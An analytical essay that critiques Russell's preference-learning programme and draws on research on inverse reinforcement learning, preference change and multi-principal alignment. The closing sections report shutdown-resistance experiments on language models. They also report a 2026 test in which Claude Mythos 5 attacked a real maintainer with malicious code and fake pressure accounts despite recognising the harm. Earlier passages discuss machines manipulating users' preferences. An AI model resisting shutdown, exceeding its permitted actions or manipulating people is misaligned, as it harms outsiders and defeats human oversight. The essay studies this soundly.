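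## Can a machine learn what people want from what they do?

In the off-switch game, Robbie defers to Harriet because he can learn something about her preferences from her decision. Under Russell's third principle, he can also learn about them from everything else she does, says or leaves undone. To learn from any of it, he needs an account of how her preferences lead to her behaviour, including her mistakes.

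### From choices to preferences

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If people always took their best option, a single choice would rule out every reward function that ranks another option higher. They don't, so researchers usually borrow the model of error that appeared in the off-switch game, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options. If Harriet can walk to work or take the bus, the probability that she walks is

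1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/β))

where *d* is how much more the walk is worth to her and β again measures how error-prone she is. If β is 1 and the walk is worth 1 more than the bus, she walks on 73 percent of days. If it is worth 3 more, she walks on 95 percent.

Robbie infers Harriet's preference from her choices. If he starts out thinking it equally likely that the walk is worth 1 more or 1 less, one walk makes him 73 percent sure that she prefers walking, and five in a row make him more than 99 percent sure. But he learns only the ratio of *d* to β. Someone who cared twice as much about walking and was twice as prone to error would walk exactly as often, so Robbie couldn't tell her from Harriet. The difference would matter if he had to weigh Harriet's walk against someone else's convenience.

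A more serious weakness is that the formula treats mistakes as random, whereas people make the same ones repeatedly. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Allowing for random error helps if the player makes the mistake once, but not if she keeps making it. Suppose Harriet falls into the same opening trap in ten games in a row, and the losing move is worth 1 less to her than the right one. If Robbie initially assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the losing move being worth 1 more to her, that probability rises to about 96 percent after the tenth game.

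Russell concludes that the machine must account for how people actually think. People can't consider every option, so they commit to large tasks and then choose among smaller ones. Someone writing an essay decides to draft the introduction, without comparing every possible string of words. Rohin Shah noted that he wasn't considering whether to become a fireman while he wrote his summary of the book. A machine would be wrong to infer that he had considered becoming one and decided against it.

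Shah had hoped that machines could learn people's biases from data, so that nobody would have to program them in. He explained to Filan that a machine can't work out what people are trying to do without also working out how they are trying to do it. A standard example of a bias is discounting the future more steeply than is plausibly rational. Robbie would then have to infer both Harriet's preferences and her biases from her behaviour alone.

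### One choice, opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. In their poker example, with Harriet as the player, she holds two kings, and the cards on the table include a third king and two tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls.

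She may want the money, and call because she has judged from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob, and call to flatter him with a big win because she has judged from his manner that he does have them. Calling is sensible under both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites here. If Bob turns over two tens, her loss could be either an expensive mistake or the result she wanted.

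Robbie could wait for a game in which Harriet knows what Bob is holding. That would settle the matter if he could assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without such an assumption, Robbie can't work out what Harriet wants from her behaviour alone, even if he knows exactly what she would do in any situation. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Harriet might want nothing and act as she does anyway, she might be perfectly rational and want at each moment only to do what she is doing, or she might always do what she wants least. All three accounts predict her behaviour perfectly.

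Scientists who face many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and found that choosing the simplest theory doesn't help. The absurd accounts are among the shortest, because each needs little more than a record of what Harriet does. A realistic account also has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length in which all her preferences are reversed and her planning is reversed to match, so Robbie can't use simplicity to work out whether Harriet likes coffee or hates it.

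These results assume a reasonable programming language, a notion that nobody has defined precisely. The claim that realistic accounts are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by arguments that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable. But most of the problem comes from the reversed twin, which doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Robbie therefore needs some assumptions that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Russell could answer that people also talk and write about their motives, which he counts as behaviour, so a machine could learn the assumptions from what they say. But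 somebody has to decide that the machine should take people at their word. The assumption that Harriet always says the reverse of what she means would fit her words just as well. Designers therefore have to supply some of the information about preferences, and to that extent the third principle is wrong to call human behaviour the *ultimate* source of it.

*Training human models is an unsolved problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the more a model allows people's actions to depart from their values, the less those actions reveal about the values. If Robbie the robot allows only for random mistakes, he will conclude from Harriet's losses at chess that she likes losing, but if he allows for every kind of mistake, he can learn nothing about her values from what she does. In 2025, Benavoli and his co-authors showed that a robot that assumes people can always rank two options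 will count their indecision as error.

### Instructions as evidence

Designers can make progress by choosing assumptions that suit a particular kind of evidence, such as an instruction. Shah points out that he would ask for a cup of coffee only if he believed somewhere nearby sold it at a reasonable price. If he is wrong, a robot should check with him before it walks hundreds of miles to get the coffee.

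*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to the reward functions that engineers write. It assumed that an engineer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would really like in the situations she has in mind. The function she writes is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those situations, but poor evidence of what she wants in any others.

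"Inverse Reward Design" tests this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. An engineer expects her robot to meet only dirt, grass and a target, so she rewards it for reaching the target and for preferring dirt to grass. Her training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but the test maps are 5 percent lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats the value it was given for lava as unreliable, because the training map had no lava and any value would have produced the same behaviour there.

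A robot that is unsure about lava may still cross it. Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and crossing it saves time worth 2. Crossing is worth 2 on average, so a robot that maximises expected value crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considered likely. Crossing would then count as −8, and the robot would go round. The robot in Russell's assistance game maximises expected value instead, so in Lavaland, where it could not ask the engineer anything, it would have ignored its own uncertainty.

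The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors labelled each kind of terrain. It also did better than the literal robot at avoiding squares that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The researchers then made the test harder by replacing the labels with 50 raw numbers for each square. Inverse reward design still worked about as well when they fitted the engineer's rewards directly to those numbers. Both robots did much worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot did worse because inverse reward design had to work from the sorted squares, which made it harder to find rewards that fitted the engineer's intentions and to work out how uncertain to be about them.

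Because it plans for the worst, the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted later versions to ask the designer questions. The researchers chose the faulty reward functions themselves or drew them at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes.

### What people leave behind

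People's surroundings are also evidence of what they want, because people have usually arranged them to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. It considers the histories that could have led to the present state and looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely. An unbroken vase in a busy room is informative because people must have been walking round it, but an intact carpet isn't, because it would look the same whether or not they liked walking on it.

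The researchers compared the algorithm with three simpler robots in small simulated worlds. The first followed its instructions literally. The second also avoided changing anything, and the third avoided changes that would make some future states unreachable.

| Test | Literal | Avoids any change | Avoids closing off options | Infers from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
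| The same, with a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Pick apples, with no instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Keep the train powered, when told to | Passed | Depended on settings | Depended on settings | Passed |
| Keep the train powered, when not told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Spare a vase that nobody had walked near | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

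The robot that avoided any change broke the toy train immediately to stop it moving. The algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that someone had been collecting them, so it picked more. In the battery tests, it inferred from a running train and one missing battery that someone wanted the train to run. Even in this simple world, the evidence couldn't separate wanting to run the train from wanting to get rid of batteries, so the algorithm also inferred that the person disliked batteries.

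The algorithm failed the last test because the person's route had never taken her near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence of what she wanted. When the researchers stopped telling the algorithm where she had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and then it spared the vase. It also had to assume how long she had been there, because picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that she wants apples, while picking two over a long afternoon suggests that she hardly cares.

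Shah and colleagues point out a larger gap. The algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. That hardly matters for a household robot but could matter a great deal for a machine that manages the climate.

The first version had to consider every possible history, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead trained neural networks to work backwards from the present, and tested them on simulated robots with moving joints. From ten snapshots of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, their method learned to run with a score of 6,917, compared with 13,236 for a robot trained on the true reward. A cruder method, which rewarded the robot for resembling the average snapshot, scored 6,245. When the cheetah ran backwards, the cruder method scored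 higher, 12,829 to 7,917. The full method was clearly better at a harder skill, balancing on one leg, which it learned fairly well from a single snapshot.

The snapshots came from another program pursuing a reward competently, so the method's assumption about behaviour was roughly correct. People's homes are harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a messy room whose owner is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumed the owner preferred the mess would leave it alone or even restore it.

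### Too few hypotheses or too many

Even if Harriet never makes a mistake, Robbie has to decide which patterns to look for in her choices. In an example from Russell's book, a paperclip is worth 80 cents to her at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If Robbie assumes that this value never changes, his best estimate will be about 31 cents, the average over a week. He will then buy her a paperclip for 25 cents on a Tuesday, which loses her 13 cents, and pass one up at 50 cents on a Saturday, when she would have gained 30. Watching her for longer will make him more confident in that estimate.

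Robbie could be allowed to consider more patterns. There are only 63 ways to divide the days of the week into two groups with different prices, and one week of accurate observations would show which is right. But Harriet's price might depend on the date instead, and the number of ways to divide the 365 days of a year into two groups has 110 digits. If Robbie thinks all of these equally likely, his observations won't help him predict the price on a date he hasn't yet seen. In the extreme case Slate Star Codex describes, he could learn only what a paperclip is worth to her at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January, when she is standing in her bedroom.

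Russell's expandable list of hypotheses is a sensible compromise, because Robbie would try hypotheses about weekdays and weekends well before hypotheses about individual dates. That should make him good at predicting what Harriet will pay, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even if he predicts well. Harriet may value paperclips more at weekends, or she may drink at weekends and overspend as a result. Both explanations fit the same receipts, yet Robbie should buy her paperclips on Saturday in the first case and talk her out of buying them in the second.

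### Which part of the world is Harriet?

The rules of the assistance game specify which actions are Harriet's. Outside the game, as Alex Turner warned, Robbie might mistake something else for her, such as her phone. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, Turner accepts that Robbie's model of the world will keep improving, because accurate predictions help with almost any aim. But Robbie could have a more accurate model and still not know which part of it to serve. Engineers could fix the model's structure in advance so that it always includes Harriet, but Robbie might then predict better by changing that structure.

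In ordinary use, a machine's behaviour can get mixed up with the human behaviour it is meant to learn from. If Robbie drafts Harriet's emails and she sends most of them unchanged because she is busy, her sent folder records his behaviour as well as hers. If he treats it all as evidence about her, he will become more and more confident in his own guesses.

This seems manageable for a household robot. Engineers could label the drafts, and Harriet would notice if Robbie accepted invitations she would have declined. Turner was thinking of a far more capable machine that works out what a person would want in situations nobody has experienced. He expected its conclusions to depend heavily on exactly what it had identified as the person, and he doubted that the problem had a clean solution, though he held this view tentatively.

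### Preferences that change

Everything so far assumes that Harriet has one set of preferences for Robbie to find. But people's preferences change with experience, which Russell calls *plasticity*, and he asks whether a machine should serve the Harriet of 2022, the Harriet of 2035 or some average of the two. The machine can't simply try to prevent change, since babies aren't born with adult preferences. Russell suspects that children acquire many of theirs by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of the people around them.

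Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, formalized the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The hidden parameter θ, which represents Harriet's preferences, is fixed in the assistance game, but in their version it can change at every step, partly in response to the machine's actions. Harriet may therefore score an action differently now than she would after her preferences changed.

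In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a machine can show Harriet conspiracy theories. She would hate this and rates the first day at −100, but it turns her into a believer, and believers rate each further day at +100. A day without conspiracy theories rates 0 and, if she has become a believer, undoes the change. Over ten days, a machine that maximizes the sum of her daily ratings gets −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by converting her and 0 by leaving her alone, so it converts her. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-run engagement implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

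Judging everything by the preferences Harriet had at the start would protect her, since ten days of conspiracy theories would then score −1,000. But if she was already a believer when the machine arrived, a machine following the same rule would try to keep her a believer. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot with this fault. It learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

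Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Some led the machine to influence people in ways they would probably not want, and others were so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action was to do nothing. The mathematics may not contain the information needed to choose between them. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Harriet hates at first and then loves, every number can stay the same, but most of us would now want the machine to encourage her.

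A machine that is unsure which of a person's preferences count can still have an incentive to change them, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Suppose that Harriet's present preferences are hard to satisfy, and the best Robbie can do for her is 60 out of 100. He could also make her want something easy and provide it in full, which would be worth 59.8 by her present standards and 100 by her new ones. If he sees just a 1 percent chance that her new preferences are the ones that count, changing her preferences is worth 0.99 × 59.8 + 0.01 × 100 = 60.2. That is more than 60, so he changes them.

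Afterwards, her behaviour would seem to justify what he did. Similarly, participants in the 2026 study of X's effect on political views kept following the activists they had found through the algorithm even after the researchers switched it off. A machine that started learning their preferences at that point would have treated those accounts as their free choice.

According to Shah's summary, the book suggests that machines could also learn people's preferences about how their own preferences change. Harriet might welcome changes that come from travel, argument or practice, and object to those that come from flattery or from hiding the other side of a question. Knowing this would let a machine distinguish the piano lessons from the conspiracy theories by how each one changes her, a distinction missing from Carroll and colleagues' numbers. The idea also fits the way people already judge influence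 on one another.

It is harder to see how Robbie would learn such preferences. Every morning Harriet shows what she likes to drink, but she rarely has a chance to show which kinds of persuasion she would accept. These preferences can also change. Once she believes the conspiracy theories, she may well say that the machine opened her eyes. Designers would have to decide that her earlier objection outweighs her later approval, while still counting her gratitude for the piano lessons.

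Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self should count. That is a fair reason to think machines can give ordinary help acceptably too. But a friend has only a few ways of changing Harriet's mind, and she knows roughly what they are. A machine that learns from millions of people could find new ways that neither she nor its designers had thought to object to.

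## Whose preferences count, and are preferences the right target?

Chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* extends the problem from Robbie serving only Harriet to machines serving everyone. Russell regards differences in taste as the easy part. A robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what the household likes to eat without becoming a vegetarian itself, and it can cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow it for a weekend. The difficulty starts when the neighbours want something that Harriet would have to give up.

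### Loyal machines and impartial ones

The simplest proposal is that Robbie should serve his owner, Harriet, and ignore everyone else. Russell imagines that Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner, which clashes with a meeting with a secretary-general, so Robbie has the secretary-general's plane delayed. If Harriet cared about other people, she would hate this, and a Robbie who knew her preferences wouldn't do it. If she were indifferent to them, she wouldn't mind, and Robbie might also steal from online bank accounts for her.

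Making Harriet liable for the damage Robbie causes only gives him a reason not to get caught. Even if the law could prevent every crime, Robbie would still push into supermarket queues, and would walk past someone having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Russell expects societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes such machines found.

Suppose instead that Robbie gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and he tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie might owe Harriet some extra loyalty, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society might compensate her for the time he spends helping others.

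Robin Hanson objects in *Russell's Human Compatible* that any extra weight on Harriet's interests could lead Robbie to steal and jump queues again. Suppose Robbie counts her interests twice. Taking $100 from a stranger who needs it as much as she does is then worth 200 − 100 = 100 to him, so Hanson is right about theft. But delaying 150 passengers by an hour to save her an hour is worth 2 − 150 = −148, so Robbie wouldn't delay the plane. The extra weight brings back the harms in which others lose about as much as she gains, and the law would still have to deal with those.

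Hanson doesn't think loyal machines are much of a problem. He says Russell pictures a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, Hanson expects the other robots to watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so that loyal robots cheat no more than smart human servants do. Rohin Shah also thought that social penalties might scale up naturally, depending on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to detect and punish people who break them.

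This reply works best when the harm has an obvious victim. A robot whose owner loses her place in a queue has reason to object. But if Robbie takes one cent from each of a million accounts, Harriet gains $10,000, and no other loyal robot can save its owner more than a cent by catching him. Owners would have to pay for shared policing, as taxpayers do now. The comparison with servants also understates the danger, because a human servant may refuse an order out of conscience, whereas a purely loyal robot would not. Hanson treats Russell's problem as one of law enforcement, which societies know something about, but he gives no reason to think that the robots enforcing the law would keep up with those breaking it.

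### Adding up what people want

Russell leans towards a form of utilitarianism in which the machine maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, and each person is the judge of what is good for them. He takes it from the economist John Harsanyi, who also gave a kind of proof. Suppose that every person maximises expected utility, that the machine does too, and that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does the machine. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

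*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

Giving people equal weight means little unless their utilities are on the same scale. Harriet may value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or she may value them at 1,000 and −1,000. Either way she will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices don't reveal which is true. If her neighbour Ivan's values are 1 and −1, Robbie should treat the two of them alike if Harriet's are the same, but nearly always favour her if hers are 1,000 and −1,000. Russell suspects that people's scales don't differ by very large factors. He thinks machines could estimate them from brain activity, or from a common currency such as extra minutes of waiting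 in an airport. That seems reasonable for small things like lollipops, though a minute isn't worth the same to everyone.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes everyone has the same beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when they don't. In their example, a robot will divide a cake that its two owners, here Harriet and Ivan, haven't seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Harriet is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Ivan is 90 percent sure it will be green. Splitting the cake in half gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Harriet if it is red and to Ivan if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

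No fixed pair of weights leads to this plan. The robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then sees. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Harriet's becomes 0.9 and Ivan's 0.1.

Both prefer the plan beforehand, but it amounts to a bet that leaves them worse off in total. Whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other nothing, while sharing would have produced 40. The rule also takes influence away from people who predict badly. If Harriet gave a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events that then happen, and Ivan gave 0.6, their weights would go from equal to about 98 to 2. Critch and Russell hoped that results like this would make joint ownership attractive enough for two nations to share a powerful system instead of racing to build one each. The rule suits that purpose if the loser still honours the deal. It is hard to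 defend as a rule for deciding whose hunger matters, because predicting badly doesn't make Ivan any less hungry.

### Kindness, envy and malice

People also have preferences about each other's well-being. In Russell's model, a person's utility is their own well-being plus someone else's multiplied by a *caring factor*. Suppose Harriet is selfish, while Ivan has a caring factor of one half towards her. Robbie maximises the sum of their utilities, in which Harriet's well-being counts 1.5 times and Ivan's counts once. If well-being is the square root of the hours of help a person gets, the best way to divide 13 hours is to give Harriet 9 and Ivan 4, which makes her well-being 3 and his 2. Ivan gets less help because he is kinder.

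Russell argues that Ivan would be content with this. His total utility is 3.5, since he enjoys Harriet's well-being too. Russell also says Ivan would resist any transfer from her to himself, but this is a mistake. At the best split, a tiny transfer leaves the sum unchanged, so if Harriet, who is selfish, loses by it, Ivan must gain. Moving a whole hour to him would raise his utility to about 3.65.

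A negative caring factor represents malice. If three people each have a caring factor of −0.4 towards Ivan, his well-being gets a total weight of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and Robbie does best by harming him. Harsanyi wanted to leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum, and Russell agrees that designers may reasonably put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice" here.

Russell thinks envy is much more common than sadism. If Ivan is unhappy about the gap between Harriet's well-being and his own, he gains when she loses, which has the same mathematical effect as malice. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, and was happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. Few people would want a machine to serve that preference. A woman who is angry that a colleague earns twice as much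 for the same job may be objecting to an injustice, but she would also look envious in this model. Robbie would have to know why she wants the gap to narrow to distinguish her from the farmer.

### Why people may misreport what they want

When Robbie served only Harriet, she had every reason to show him what she wanted, but when he serves several people, each may gain by exaggerating. Suppose Robbie sets the office heating to the average of three requests. Harriet wants 20 degrees and her colleagues want 22 and 24, so if they all ask for what they want, he chooses 22. If Harriet asks for 14 instead, the average falls to 20, the temperature she wants.

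In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, extended the assistance game to several people. They applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that if nobody can ever gain by misleading the robot, then either one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible. A robot that chooses partly at random can only mix rules of roughly these kinds. They also simulated two people teaching a robot by moving around a small grid. One of them did best by behaving honestly when their tastes were similar, but by misleading the robot when their tastes conflicted.

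In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly work out the best way for someone to exaggerate their preferences, so designers can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent it. They gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks within a day.

Honesty alone would not be enough, as the first paper showed with a *bandit* model, named after slot machines. Each lever can be worth different amounts to different people. The robot watches people pull levers, without seeing what they gain, and then chooses one lever for everyone. If three levers are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Harriet, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ivan, each person pulls their favourite, which is worth 0.6 to the two of them combined. The middle lever is worth 0.8 combined, but the robot never sees anyone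 pull it. The robot can copy the choice of one perfectly rational person, but with two such people its losses can keep growing for as long as it runs.

More encouragingly, people have less reason to lie about their preferences if they must live with what they demonstrate. Suppose Harriet values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and two other people have voted for her second and third choices, one each. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice gets her 0.4. But if each voter first has to try the option they vote for, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that in votes like this one, the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth. This could work well for colleagues who share a robot, but it is much less useful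 for climate policy, which nobody can try out alone beforehand.

Companies have the same problem when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that with *k* raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie will do at least *k* times worse than the best possible policy in the worst case.

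Their compromise uses medians. In the office, the median request is 22 degrees, and it stays at 22 if Harriet asks for 14. Under further assumptions about the data and the available policies, raters have only a small incentive to lie, and it shrinks as each rater answers more questions. But a median reflects little of how strongly anyone feels, which a utilitarian sum is meant to count.

### Are preferences the right target?

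*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop treating preferences as the target. One reason is that preferences are incomplete. Harriet may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a comfortable country with no political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not consider them equal, since an extra $100 a year in one of them wouldn't decide it for her. A utility function has to give each option a number. If her robot, Robbie, scores the options 51 and 50, he has a reason to steer her towards the higher-scoring one even though she has no preference between them.

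They also argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. If Harriet picks a film because her sister is in it, a robot that records only her choice may offer her more films of the same type. Decision theory covers how to satisfy a preference, but not whether anyone should satisfy it, which was the problem with the farmer's preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would help Harriet think about emigrating without pretending to know which country is better, and would refuse to hurt Ivan for her. The researchers point out that RLHF already works partly like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it would improve their own lives. Standards can also protect people whom a majority would outvote.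 For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, but the standards could give the copyright holders a veto.

Role-based standards can avoid the Somalia problem, since Robbie can serve Harriet within agreed limits and nobody has to buy an impartial machine. But Robbie is then a loyal machine with rules, so Russell's point about loopholes applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for machines that can reason about how a norm applies in new situations, but to do that well, Robbie would have to know what people want the norm for. Negotiators can also exaggerate, as Harriet did about the heating. Where no real agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people *would* agree to, which Robbie could hardly predict without knowing what people want. They accept that preferences remain useful as evidence about values, so they are closer to Russell than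 their title suggests.

Russell's best defence is that he uses "preferences" for everything a person cares about, including keeping promises and how a decision was made. In one of his examples, Harriet wants to climb Everest, and a robot that carried her to the summit would have misunderstood her, because she wanted the challenge. This broad definition answers the complaint that preferences are selfish or concern only the present moment. The objection that preferences are incomplete remains, because a utility function over whole futures still ranks every pair of them.

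The wide definition also makes preferences harder to learn. Absurd accounts of what Harriet wants already fit her behaviour as well as sensible ones do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this gets worse when a utility function can take any form. Many of the possible functions would also take far too long to maximise. Designers therefore have to restrict what a machine can believe about people, and each restriction may leave out something the wide definition was meant to include. Russell's definition is much wider than anything developers use. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even within frameworks meant to allow for different values.

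A list of preferences also omits the reasoning behind them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to tell moral progress from arbitrary change. If Harriet gives up meat, her new preference looks the same whether an argument convinced her or an advertisement wore her down. For similar reasons, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that checking whether a machine satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want. Russell replies that a machine could also learn which kinds of persuasion Harriet accepts, but this depends on evidence that she rarely gives.

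*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but it criticizes the alternative of negotiated norms because negotiation may simply endorse the bad values of the people negotiating. A town that despises a minority could agree, by an orderly procedure, on norms that harm that minority. The paper therefore argues for an objective floor that no preference or agreement can override, and accepts that this would rule out a great deal of what people want. Such a floor would protect the minority, but somebody has to decide where to set it, and people disagree about that too. Russell is closer to this view than his first principle suggests. Designers who tell a machine to ignore malice have already set part of a floor, and they can't have learned where to set it just by watching how people behave.

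## Do capable machines acquire common sense and restraint?

In 2019 nobody could test whether a machine that understood people would also refrain from hurting them, because no machine understood people well enough. Melanie Mitchell expected general intelligence to take many decades, if not centuries, and to come with social judgment. Yann LeCun expected engineers to build effective safeguards into their machines' objectives. Russell, by contrast, expected machines to keep pursuing an objective after people would want them to stop.

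Mitchell's timetable looks much too slow. Seven years after her essay, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and can do about four in ten freelance projects to a professional standard, though one could argue that a system which fails the other six isn't generally intelligent. Mitchell also wrote that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment. If every reckless machine counts as not yet general, no evidence could disprove her prediction. A fairer test is whether machines have shown more restraint as they have become more capable.

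### Switching a model off in the middle of a task

A simple way to test the coffee calculation is to give a machine an errand and then tell it that it is about to be shut down. Schlatter and colleagues tried this on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate.

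Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could just as well count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also doubts that the experiment shows much about cases where both the request to shut down and the reason for it are clear. A model that carries on may just be following its first instruction, to finish the questions.

That last explanation doesn't weaken Russell's argument, because his Robbie also resists only to finish his errand. The models that complied are more of a problem for him. A machine that maximised its score on the questions would avoid the shutdown every time, just as Robbie presses the button even if the risk to the coffee is one in a million, so most of these models are not maximising their scores. Resisting shutdown to finish a quiz is also very different from resisting it when the result would be a catastrophe, and Thorstad points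 out that the claim that machines would do the latter needs its own evidence.

### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it look for a piece of secret data on a practice network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. The institute had also set up the exercise wrongly, leaving no apparent solution.

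Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

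The institute had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It said "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models trained to act as people intend (alignment training), according to the news site Cyber Daily. The testers had relied on something like the social judgment Mitchell predicted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then investigated what the model had understood. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns in a simulation, where it could do no damage. Separately, they asked it whether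 an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This counts against Mitchell's prediction. The model had enough common sense to give the right answer, but it did not act on that answer. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. For three of the six, the finding depends on how the question was worded, because the gap between their answers and their actions was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

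One explanation is that the question of harm often did not arise. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this.

### Reasoning towards the convenient answer

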